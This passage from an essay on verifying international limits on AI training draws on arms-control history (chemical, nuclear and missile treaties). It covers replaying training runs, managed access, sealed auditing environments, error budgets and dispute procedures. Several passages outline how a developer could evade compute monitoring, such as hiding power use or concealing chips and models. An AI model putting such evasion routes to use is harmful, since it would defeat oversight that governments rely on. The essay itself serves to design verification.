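The largest of these runs would need as much power as a small city, and analysts could look for new substations, cooling equipment and construction work. The smallest would fit into an ordinary commercial building. A developer could also reduce the power needed by training more slowly, and the largest run would need only about 11 megawatts if it took a year. Alternatively, the developer could hide the data centre beside a steelworks that already uses a lot of power. Power use alone also does not distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing.

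For smaller runs, the chips are easier to trace than the electricity. Investigators could compare factory output and sales records with the register to find missing chips. Scher and colleagues would combine this tracking with intelligence, mandatory reports and whistleblowers, and would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips outside a monitored site. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would take about five years to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which their draft bans training.

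Replaying declared runs cannot reveal an undeclared data centre, because the developer files no hashes for the work done there. Compute accounting cannot reveal it either, because it covers only chips the verifier already knows about.

A declared run may still contain a clue to undeclared activity, as North Korea's declared plant did. A developer might use a secret model to generate training data for a declared one. The declared run would replay correctly, but the developer would have to explain where the data came from. If the stated source could not have produced it, the verifier would know that another model probably existed, but not where it was.

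Once investigators have a location, the chemical convention's slow inspection timetable would work better for finding chips than for finding models. An operator could erase a model in minutes, or carry a copy out in a private car that inspectors are not allowed to search. It would struggle to remove 32,000 chips with their racks, cables and cooling in five days without anyone noticing. An agreement should therefore make having an undeclared data centre a violation, whatever its owner ran there. Inspectors could then prove a breach by counting chips and comparing serial numbers with the register, even if every disk was blank.

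## Managed access and the protection of secrets

Managed access lets an inspected party hide secrets as long as it shows inspectors enough to judge compliance. Inspectors searching a weapons depot for nerve gas, for example, may come across the design of a nuclear missile. Replaying an AI training run to check it also risks exposing secrets, because the machine that replays the run has to hold the model itself.

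### How much access an agreement can bear

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this dilemma is the main reason why states so seldom limit their weapons. In their model, one state could arm in secret, and the other watches it and can respond by arming too or attacking. The watching state needs enough access to be likely to catch a violation in time. But the same access may show it where the other side is weak. If it learns so much that exploiting the knowledge would pay better than keeping the agreement, the first state cannot safely let it in. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if:

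least access that deters cheating ≤ most access that is safe to give

An agreement requires more inspection when cheating is more tempting, or when the weapon is small or looks like something civilian. States can accept less inspection when other secrets lie close to whatever the inspectors have to check. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, states could accept any amount of inspection, so they could always agree, however great the temptation to cheat.

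States can avoid the problem if spies or satellites see enough on their own. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, when battleships took years to build in open dockyards. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have revealed what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

In Iraq after 1991, the inspectors' need for access conflicted with the government's need to protect its secrets. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had no hidden weapons, inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapon programmes but also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to these sites. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as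 a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

The theory is harder to apply in advance, because neither side of the inequality can be measured and governments change their minds about both. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to inspections in the 1980s partly because they decided that their generals were protecting bureaucratic incompetence more than military strength. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can also plead secrecy, so their statements are imperfect evidence of how much damage an inspection would have done. The model also covers only information that helps in a war or an arms race, whereas a chemical company also worries about what its competitors might learn. For an AI developer these concerns overlap, because stolen weights would be useful to both a rival company and a rival army.

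Better measurements can make an agreement possible. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed monitoring a single factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* describes the machine that the Americans installed at Votkinsk in Russia, which X-rayed only two thin slices of each missile canister leaving by rail. This was enough to rule out the first stage of a banned SS-20, even inside the shell of a permitted SS-25.

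### From "anywhere, any time" to managed access

The chemical weapons talks went through a similar retreat. In April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft convention in Geneva. Smithson describes its central feature as inspections at any time and place with no right of refusal. Covington (1991), a colonel who headed the chemical weapons negotiations branch of the US Joint Staff, says the slogan of inspection at any time and place went well beyond what the United States intended. According to him, the draft promised unimpeded access to any place a government controlled, which would have covered every factory in the Soviet Union but few private American ones.

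By 1990 the negotiators were considering which sites a rival might name. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, listed a nuclear missile assembly plant, a communications facility and a military command complex among the possibilities. The accusing state could also send an observer. Britain had tried out the procedure in six practice inspections at government sites. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of the British parliament, their purpose was to test whether the country could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security interests.

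In the early exercises, the hosts granted access little by little. Inspectors who had argued their way into a building and found it empty became more suspicious and demanded more access. The British then devised "random selective access". At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose 20% of the bunkers in the secure area to inspect. The inspectors waited while staff masked sensitive features, and someone checked that the staff carried nothing away.

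At another site, which designed and produced parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided the most sensitive building into about 40 zones and offered access to up to 20% of them. Although one inspector was a nuclear scientist, the shrouds and closed zones prevented the team from working out what the building was for.

A team that freely chooses eight zones out of 40 to visit has a 20% chance of finding weapons kept in a single zone, 50% if they are spread over three zones and 92% if they are in ten. The method was therefore good evidence against a large store but weak evidence against a few shells. Cooper thought that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them, which is more than these figures support. Choosing the zones also gave inspectors less reason to feel that their hosts were steering them.

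In May 1991 Bush, now president, called for a finished treaty by the middle of 1992. He dropped American demands for the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and to keep 2% of the stockpile until every state with such weapons had joined the treaty. The main remaining obstacle was challenge inspections. In July the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia proposed a much milder version. The challenged state could spend up to six and a half days negotiating access, could close particular buildings to the inspectors, and had the final say on what they saw. If it refused them access to something, it had to offer another way to settle their concern.

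According to Covington, France and Germany led the criticism of this plan, while China and the non-aligned countries were surprisingly supportive. Critics said the plan would make verification impossible. Covington conceded that its sponsors had deliberately weighted it towards the challenged state's security. A British minister nevertheless told parliament that month that intrusive challenge inspections remained essential (Hansard, 1991).

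The final text lies between the two American positions. In June 1992 the negotiators had still not agreed on some details of challenge inspections, so the chairman of the talks wrote them himself. His *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (Conference on Disarmament, 1992) presents the result as a balance between assurance, the sovereign rights of the inspected state and the prevention of abuse. The host could still limit access inside the site, but it no longer had the final say over whether inspectors could enter, and the longest wait for entry fell to four and a half days.

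### What the host may hide

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex lists measures that the host may take during a challenge inspection:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- shroud displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers and switch off instruments that display data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's three schedules, or the products these break down into
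- ask the inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a building
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual members of the team to certain places.

The restriction on samples works much like the X-ray slices at Votkinsk. A full analysis of the residue in a reactor could reveal a company's recipe, but the restricted test shows only whether the residue contains something on the list.

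A host that uses these protections must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use the protections to conceal a breach. Cooper advised hosts to decide beforehand, for every sensitive site, the smallest part of a missile or a room that they had to hide. They could then begin with a restrictive offer and relax it as far as that limit.

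Nobody has tested these rules in a real challenge inspection, but the first routine inspections in the United States showed that a host can be obstructive without having a secret to protect. Smithson recounts that one team brought the wrong adapter for its equipment, and its American escorts would neither lend it one nor let it buy one nearby. The escorts also stopped inspectors from weighing containers of chemical agent, citing safety, although industry often weighs such containers. They were more cooperative on some later visits, but in 1998 Congress added exemptions that Smithson considers damaging to the treaty, including a presidential right to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and a ban on sending samples abroad for analysis.

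The IAEA's Additional Protocol also provides for managed access, but in less detail. Under Article 7 of the model text, a state may request managed access to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. Military secrecy in general is not on the list, although the United States added a national security exclusion to its own protocol. The agency and the state work out the methods, but inspectors must still be able to do what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state may also say in its declaration where it expects to need managed access. An AI developer could similarly identify particular files in its declaration, so that it and the inspectors could agree on how to protect them before an inspection began.

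### Covers and information barriers

Under New START, inspectors had to count the re-entry vehicles on a missile, but the shape of the vehicles was secret. The host could therefore cover each one, as long as the number was still visible from outside. Under the earlier START I, the United States had complained that some Russian covers were so large that inspectors could not be sure how many re-entry vehicles were underneath.

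Covering a sensitive object does not work when inspectors need to know what the object is. A future treaty might require them to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. A radiation detector could do this, but the gamma-ray energies it records also reveal details of the warhead's design. The UK government (2010) points out that unrestricted access to warheads would expose national secrets and breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids spreading knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons.

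An information barrier is a device between the detector and the inspector. It compares the measurements with criteria both sides agreed in advance, for instance that the container holds more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium, and shows the inspector only a pass or fail result. Britain and Norway began developing a simple, fairly cheap one together in 2007.

Both sides have to trust the same electronics, whichever side builds them. If the host builds the device, the inspectors may suspect a hidden switch that makes an empty box pass. If the inspectors build it, the host may suspect a hidden memory that stores the measurements. The inspectors also can't take the device home to examine it after it has measured a warhead, because it may have stored secrets.

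To check for tampering, inspectors can choose one of several identical measuring devices to use and another to take apart. This catches tampering with individual devices, but not a flaw designed into every copy of a chip. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore presented a detector that used the processor of the Apple II home computer. The chip dates from the 1970s, when nobody had a reason to sabotage it for this purpose, and it is simple enough to examine in detail. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on measuring systems with information barriers from 1996 to 2002, but never put one into use.

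### A sealed environment for the replay

The computer that performs a replay needs the weights, training data, code and settings in usable form, so a replay has no equivalent of a warhead's visible exterior. A glimpse of a warhead might give a rival's engineers a useful hint, but a copy of the weights would give them the finished model, and the rest of the transcript would help them train the next one.

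Random selection also protects secrets less well in a training run than it did in the British bunkers. Inspectors who saw 20% of the bunkers did not learn what was in the others. Every checkpoint, however, contains a complete set of weights, so a single segment from near the end of the run would expose almost the whole model. Sampling limits how much of the training data an audit exposes, but the weights need separate protection.

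The usual proposal is to let only machines process the secret information. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic jointly inspected a program and then ran it on private data from several organisations. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a set of security features in commercial chips. Harack thinks these features are good enough for ordinary commercial audits but would not rely on them against the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, with hashes used to check that the developer has supplied the true data.

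With a neutral centre, the developer would still have to send its most valuable files off its premises. Cankaya's sealed auditing environment avoids this because it is in the developer's own data centre, and no confidential data leaves the building, even encrypted.

The environment's three clusters, one from each side and one from a third party, also split the problem that held back information barriers in two. A false "pass" would be possible only if the verifier's own machine also produced it. If the verifier's machine were set up to hide part of the model in the result, the developer's machine would produce a different result and nothing would leave the room. Each side therefore relies mainly on its own computer. Both sides still have to trust the components that move data and hold back the result, but Cankaya wants these to be simple analogue parts that both can inspect.

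Comparing machines this way is easier for a replayed training run than for a warhead, because a replay can match to the last digit, while two radiation detectors never record exactly the same counts.

After the first audit, the verifier's cluster would contain a copy of the model. The cluster would have to remain under guard, and the developer would want to wipe or destroy its memory before it left the building. The cluster could also be programmed to report false disagreements, each of which would leak one bit of information. The parties would therefore need to investigate frequent disagreements even if the developer had declared the run honestly.

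If the environment releases only "pass" or "fail", it cannot leak the weights at any useful speed. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and 10,000 verdicts would release at most 10,000 bits, less than a billionth of that. Small secrets are more vulnerable because 20 yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among a million, which might be enough to discover an unusual training setting. The parties should therefore fix the questions in advance and let the verifier choose only the segments.

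Protecting a developer's secrets is harder if an agreement also requires tests of how dangerous a model is. Harack notes that the verifier may need to hide the contents of such tests, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may also contain such knowledge. The developer would then have to let in a program it could not fully read, and its main protection would be a strict limit on the program's output.

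Some files, such as training data from a military customer, might be too sensitive even for the sealed environment. The chemical convention's duty to offer an alternative would help, but a developer could still hide violations in the segments it planned to withhold. An agreement could limit withheld segments to, say, 1% of a run's computation and require the developer to name them when it files their hashes, before it knows which segments will be inspected.

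Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of NVIDIA chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. These trials are much smaller than a frontier training run, but they address a developer's main concern, which is whether a determined attacker could extract any information.

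### When better analysis exposes more

A sealed environment protects only what goes into it, and the verifier also receives declarations, chip counts and perhaps power readings. Daley argues that improved AI will extract more information from all of them. A list of jobs with their times and chips might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and publications, even a narrow report could show when the next model is due. The verifier can also store the data and analyse it again years later with better systems.

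Daley expects this to create a vicious circle. The developer fears what future analysis might find, so it offers less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the developer's fear. A better monitoring tool can therefore make an agreement less likely, even though it catches more violations.

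Better analysis reduces both terms of the earlier inequality, the access a verifier needs and the access that is safe to give. The outcome depends on which falls faster, and Daley offers no measurements of either. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) suggests why the outcome may vary between technologies. In Daley's summary, missile silos are easy to recognise and stand apart from civilian life, whereas a fermenter in a commercial plant may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. He places AI training between these cases. The data centre is easy to see, but it may do commercial, scientific and military work on the same chips.

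The circle in Daley's argument mostly affects declarations that the verifier can read. A pass-or-fail verdict reveals at most one bit, however much analysis improves. A hash is similarly safe if the developer first adds a long random number to the file. Without that number, the verifier could guess the contents of a short file, such as a list of settings, by hashing every likely version until one matched.

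The parties could reveal less by filing the details of each job as a hash, disclosing the details only for sampled jobs, and having the sealed environment add up the total computation. The verifier then could not look for oddities in the full list. Alternatively, the parties could release the readable list six months late, which would reveal less about current plans but give less warning of a violation.

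Daley wants any such channel to have "filterability", meaning that it separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He recommends testing how much information leaks when someone asks many questions and combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture whether a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Filtering also could not stop intelligence agencies from studying power lines and hiring, as they would without an agreement. When a developer weighs the harm of being inspected, it should count only what the verifier could learn beyond what those agencies could learn anyway.

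## What happens when an inspection finds a discrepancy

If an inspector finds that a container weighs less than its label states, the discrepancy may or may not be a violation. Many discrepancies have ordinary causes, such as a typing error or a badly adjusted scale, so inspection agreements provide several steps between finding a discrepancy and accusing anyone of a violation.

The inspectors first ask for an explanation and measure again. If a nuclear plant's material accounts still don't balance, the IAEA may have the operator redo the whole inventory, which is slow and costly. Technical experts from both sides then discuss whatever remains unexplained. If they can't settle it, a political body decides whether the state has broken the agreement, and it may refer the case to another body that can impose penalties, usually the UN Security Council. These last steps depend on what other governments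 are willing to do.

### Who decides and who can block a decision

The missile treaties left disputes to commissions of diplomats and technical specialists from the two countries. The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, and New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission that had to meet at least twice a year. The commissions met in private, which let a government correct a mistake without public embarrassment. But they could act only by agreement, so either side could block a decision, and there was no higher body to appeal to.

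Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member dissatisfied with another's explanation can ask the Executive Council to obtain a better one or to have experts examine the matter. The council needs 28 votes, two-thirds of its 41 members, to demand that a state correct a problem. It can then take the case to the conference of all members, which can suspend a state's rights by two-thirds of the votes cast. In July 2020 the council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in the attacks of March 2017. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

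The IAEA's board has 35 members and can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting. Under the model agreement, the board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, without having to prove that the state diverted anything. A state may take most other disputes to an arbitration tribunal, but not this finding.

| Forum | Who decides | Can the accused state block a finding alone? | What can follow |
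|---|---|---|---|
| Missile treaty commissions | The two parties, by agreement | Yes | Countermeasures or withdrawal by the other party |
| Chemical convention's council and conference | Two-thirds of the council's members, or of the votes cast in the conference | No | Loss of rights, or referral to the UN |
| IAEA board | Majority of votes cast | No | Referral to the Security Council |

The last two forums still depend on the Security Council for binding penalties, which any of its five permanent members can veto. A majority can therefore establish that China or the United States has broken a rule, but can't make the UN punish either country.

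### Converted submarines and bombers

New START let a country remove a launcher or bomber from the count by making it unable to use nuclear weapons. The United States did this to four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, apparently by removing the device that pushes the missile out and bolting the covers shut. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers. TASS, the Russian news agency, reported in February 2018 that Moscow could not confirm that these 56 tubes and 41 bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons.

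By 2021 Russia was also counting four silos that the United States used for training. The Day's *Russia accuses U.S. of violating nuclear pact ahead of summit* reports that, by Russia's count, the United States was 101 over the limit of 800, and that the United States maintained it was in full compliance.

The two sides mostly agreed about what the Americans had done to the submarines but disagreed about what the treaty required, so more inspections could not have settled the dispute. The treaty gave each side the right to confirm the results of a conversion, but it did not explicitly require the conversion to be permanent. If the other side found the conversion method ambiguous, the owner had to demonstrate it, though not necessarily to the other side's satisfaction. In 2017, the two governments considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but they never issued one.

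Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, judged that the United States had acted in good faith but would probably have raised the same objections in Russia's place. They suggested that a new treaty require the method the United States had used earlier to convert four missile submarines to carry cruise missiles, because Russia had already accepted it.

The dispute was still open when New START expired, eight years after Russia's public complaint, and no new treaty followed. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* then reported that the Air Force could restore nuclear capability to the 30 bombers that carry only conventional weapons. Russia was evidently right that the bomber conversions were reversible, although that does not make them a violation. A similar dispute could arise over AI chips that a developer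 claims to have made unusable for training, so the parties should agree on an acceptable method of disabling chips before anyone uses it.

### A banned cruise missile

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty was over whether Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in 2014. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the evidence came from American intelligence.

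Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible alone, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

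Russia denied everything and asked for details. The United States was slow to give them because they might have exposed its sources, and it did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. The Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017 without result. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister and launcher to journalists and foreign officers, and gave its range as 480 kilometres. The United States and its allies did not attend, since nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its canister. The United States left the treaty that August, six years after first raising the matter, and Russia kept the missile.

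### The end of inspections under New START

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, from mid-2021 they discussed resuming inspections but could not agree, and in August 2022 Russia used a provision of the treaty's protocol to close its sites to inspectors. Russia complained that its own inspectors could not get equal access to American sites. The Bilateral Consultative Commission was due to meet in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the session.

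In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty altogether. The Russian Foreign Ministry blamed American hostility over Ukraine, Ukrainian attacks on bases covered by the treaty, and the converted launchers and bombers, which it now called part of a material breach. It promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States proposed an emergency session of the commission the next month, and Russia refused.

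According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States had high confidence that Russia had not greatly exceeded the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought it might have gone slightly above the limit on deployed warheads during parts of the year. Without inspections, the United States could use satellites to rule out a large violation but not a small one. The report acknowledges that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, this was one of three consecutive annual reports in which the United States could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit.

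In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not formally answered when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Twelve days after the expiry, an American official told an audience in Washington that he knew of no informal agreement to do so, according to RFE/RL.

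Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries have had a forum for such talks since 2010, and that they are not negotiating limits. No inspections are taking place, and because no treaty is in force, adding warheads would not break any agreed limit.

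### Iran and the IAEA

In 2019 IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at a site near Tehran that Iran had never declared as nuclear, and they later found more at other sites. The agency asked for explanations, judged the answers not credible and reported to its board, which passed several resolutions telling Iran to cooperate. In May 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites as part of a programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June, six years after inspectors found the first particles, the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance, but it put off a referral to the Security Council.

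Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since.

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. The Security Council had lifted them ten years earlier as part of a nuclear deal, but any country in the deal could start a 30-day countdown to their return. Only a new resolution could stop the countdown, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August, and attempts to stop it failed. Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are legally back in force.

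The sanctions have not reopened the sites to inspectors. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA last knew of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material monthly, but by November 2026 they had been unable to for 17 months. The agency also does not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it holds any nuclear material. Iran had told the agency about the plant shortly before the war, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began.

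At the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran argues that it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks like those of February 2026. Its ambassador told the board that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reports in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The IAEA says its inspectors could return at short notice and has suggested starting with gradual technical measures.

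### Failing to detect and failing to respond

The INF dispute was mainly a failure of response rather than of detection, as with the Syrian bombs that came to light in 2026. The United States knew about the missile years before the treaty ended but found no penalty short of withdrawal that changed Russia's behaviour. Better inspections might have convinced more allies sooner, but they would not have given Washington another way to pressure Russia.

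A weak response to a violation can also make later violations harder to detect. When Russia closed its bases to inspectors, the Americans knew at once that it had broken the inspection rules. They could not make Russia reopen the bases, so they could no longer check the number of warheads. Military action can have the same effect. In Iran it destroyed or damaged the enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to account for the uranium.

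Formal agreements still help with the response. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that they create a shared understanding that cheating matters. That understanding helps less if the parties have not decided what happens after a violation is found. For an AI agreement, extra replays would make violations easier to find, but they would not make up for a commission that either side can block.

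### Why an honest replay might fail

A failed replay of a training run would raise the same first question as a light container, namely whether someone cheated or something broke. Even where exact replay has removed the need for a numerical tolerance, the mismatch itself does not identify its cause:

| Cause | What the verifier would see | How to test the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the verifier's replay | The mismatch disappears on a second attempt | Repeat the segment on another machine |
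| Fault in the original run | One segment fails in the same way every time | Narrow the fault down to one step and compare it with the chips' repair records |
| Wrong software version or setting declared | Many segments fail from a certain date | Replay them with the corrected version |
| Lost or damaged files | Data is missing or does not match its hash | Use a backup, or replay from an earlier checkpoint |
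| Deceit | Any of these patterns | Draw more segments at random |

Memory faults are rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, one that found up to one error per billion device-hours and another that found up to 30. At those rates, the example run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 69 million chip-hours, would contain between 0.07 and two memory errors. Other hardware faults can also cause errors, and Google's engineers wrote in 2023 that they expected undetected hardware errors of all kinds to affect the training of their Gemini model every week or two.

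Suppose ten such errors each change the weights in a different one of the run's 10,000 intervals. A verifier that replays 296 intervals, enough for a 95% chance of catching the larger violation described earlier, has a 26% chance of hitting at least one error. If it audited 40 honest runs with this many errors, about ten would fail. Repeating the replay would not help, because the fault is part of the developer's record. A developer could reduce the problem by checking its own run for errors during training and reporting any it found before the verifier draws its sample.

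### False alarms in a million checks

A verifier that checks many companies for years, or checks single steps instead of long intervals, could easily reach a million checks. Even a small error rate would then produce a lot of work:

| Chance that an honest check fails | False alarms in a million checks | Left after one repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.01 |
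| 0.0001% | 1 | practically none |

The last column assumes that the errors occur independently in the verifier's own replays. If they are in the original records, repeating the replay removes none of them. At an error rate of 0.1%, an investigator who needed two days for each alarm would take about nine years to investigate all the alarms.

The number of failures in each run is more informative than the total. At 296 replays per run, a million checks would cover about 3,400 runs. An error rate of 0.01% would produce about 100 false alarms, nearly all of them alone in their runs. A developer that had falsified 100 of a run's 10,000 intervals would fail three replays on average, while only about four in a million honest runs would have three or more failures. Two failures would be weaker evidence, since one or two of the 3,400 honest runs would probably have that many.

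This reasoning assumes that honest errors are independent, but a faulty chip or a wrong software setting can spoil many intervals of the same run. Several failures in one run are therefore a good reason to investigate, but they do not prove cheating.

An error budget is an agreed number of failures that the parties regard as normal. A cheater would exploit the budget if the verifier ignored every failure within it. If the verifier ignored one failure per run, its chance of catching a developer with 100 false intervals would fall from 95% to 80%, and it would need about 465 replays instead of 296 to restore it. It would be safer to investigate every failure briefly and use the budget only to decide when to begin a fuller investigation. Cankaya proposes a similar budget for the computers in the sealed environment, whose false disagreements could leak secrets.

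### From a second replay to a pause in training

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, and Cankaya wants the parties to agree on stages of disclosure that end by attributing a mismatch to either error or malice. Combined with a second replay at the start, their ideas suggest a sequence like this:

1. The verifier repeats the failed segment on a different machine. If the second result matches the declaration, it records a fault and closes the case.
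2. The developer explains the mismatch and supplies logs, backups or a corrected software version. The verifier tests the explanation by replaying the segment again.
3. The verifier draws more segments from the same run, and perhaps from other runs on the same chips. It may also interview staff or inspect the data centre.
4. The sealed environment releases more than a pass or fail, such as the hashes of the files involved or the size of the mismatch. If that is not enough, the developer's own employees examine the records, and then a few of the verifier's inspectors read the code.
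5. In an extreme case, the developer turns off some or all of its chips while the investigation continues.
6. The governments decide whether there has been a violation and what penalty to apply.

Drawing more segments takes little work compared with the later steps. In the example with 100 false intervals, a second sample of 296 would raise the overall chance of finding at least one to almost 99.8%. It would help much less if only one interval had been altered. In that case, the mismatch may be the only evidence, so the investigators would probably have to examine how the weights changed. Baker and colleagues note that the extra work also gives developers a reason to keep good records.

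Reading the code breaks the confidentiality that the sealed environment protects, so the parties should reserve it for serious cases. Pausing a run on 32,000 chips would cost about $1.5 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations, not counting the delay to the developer's next model. A rival government might demand pauses just to cause that delay. But if training continues for months while diplomats argue, the developer may finish the forbidden model before they reach a decision. The agreement could limit the first pause to, say, ten days and require the verifier to show that the mismatch persisted on two machines. It could also let the developer save the state of the training run before stopping, so that an innocent company could resume where it left off.

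A developer might also commit many small violations, each with a plausible excuse. Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of the penalty for ambiguous violations, or the full penalty with some probability. Under either approach, penalties would add up for a developer who kept making excuses, but an innocent developer with unreliable chips would sometimes be penalized too. A government that accepts penalties only for proven violations would probably reject both approaches.

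### What the parties must settle beforehand

The parties should test the equipment together before the agreement takes effect, using runs that both sides know to be honest and runs with planted errors. They could then base the error budget on measured error rates for each type of chip and software, and revise it when developers change either. If they wait for the first real mismatch, each side will favour whichever error rate helps its case.

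Each step also needs a deadline. The verifier might have one day for the second replay, the developer ten days to explain the mismatch, and both sides 30 days to finish the additional replays. Without deadlines, a developer can keep offering explanations until the result no longer matters. American officials spent six years on the INF dispute, and an AI company could train several generations of models in that time.

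Technical staff can carry out the first three steps without asking a political body for permission. The later decisions are harder. If the United States and China set up a commission that acts only by agreement, the accused side can stop an investigation before it reaches the code or the chips. The return of UN sanctions on Iran suggests a way around this. The next step could begin automatically on a fixed date unless both governments agreed to cancel it. An accuser could abuse such a rule, so it would suit additional samples or a short pause better than a permanent penalty. The parties could also ask three technical arbitrators, one chosen by each side and the third by the other two, to decide whether a mismatch had an innocent cause.

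In the INF dispute, the United States could not show everything it knew about the Russian missile without endangering its sources. A failed replay avoids this problem because it comes from the developer's own files, and both sides, or an arbitrator with a third computer, can repeat it in the sealed environment. The two sides would then argue about what caused the mismatch rather than whether it existed. Evidence from spies or whistleblowers would still be hard to share without exposing them.

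The agreement must also specify how to treat a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues propose either presuming that the refusing party is hiding a violation or making the refusal itself a violation. The second option is easier to apply because nobody has to prove what the missing records contained. It resembles the IAEA board's power to act when inspectors cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing.

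That rule needs exceptions. COVID-19 justified pausing inspections, and a data centre damaged by fire or an attack may be unsafe to enter. A pause could expire after 60 days unless both governments renewed it, and the developer would have to preserve its records and keep filing hashes in the meantime. If a government still refused to readmit inspectors, the other could withhold its own data and access, as the United States did in 2023. But that would leave both sides knowing less, so it would be better to agree beforehand on a penalty that doesn't reduce verification, such as the loss of access to imported chips.

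## Where training runs differ from missiles, chemicals and nuclear material

Shorter intervals, firmer deadlines or a better sealed environment could fix many weaknesses in a system for checking training runs. Some differences from the older treaties are harder to remove because they come from the technology or the rivalry around it. A few of these differences make training runs easier to check than missiles or plutonium.

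### A limit that loses its meaning

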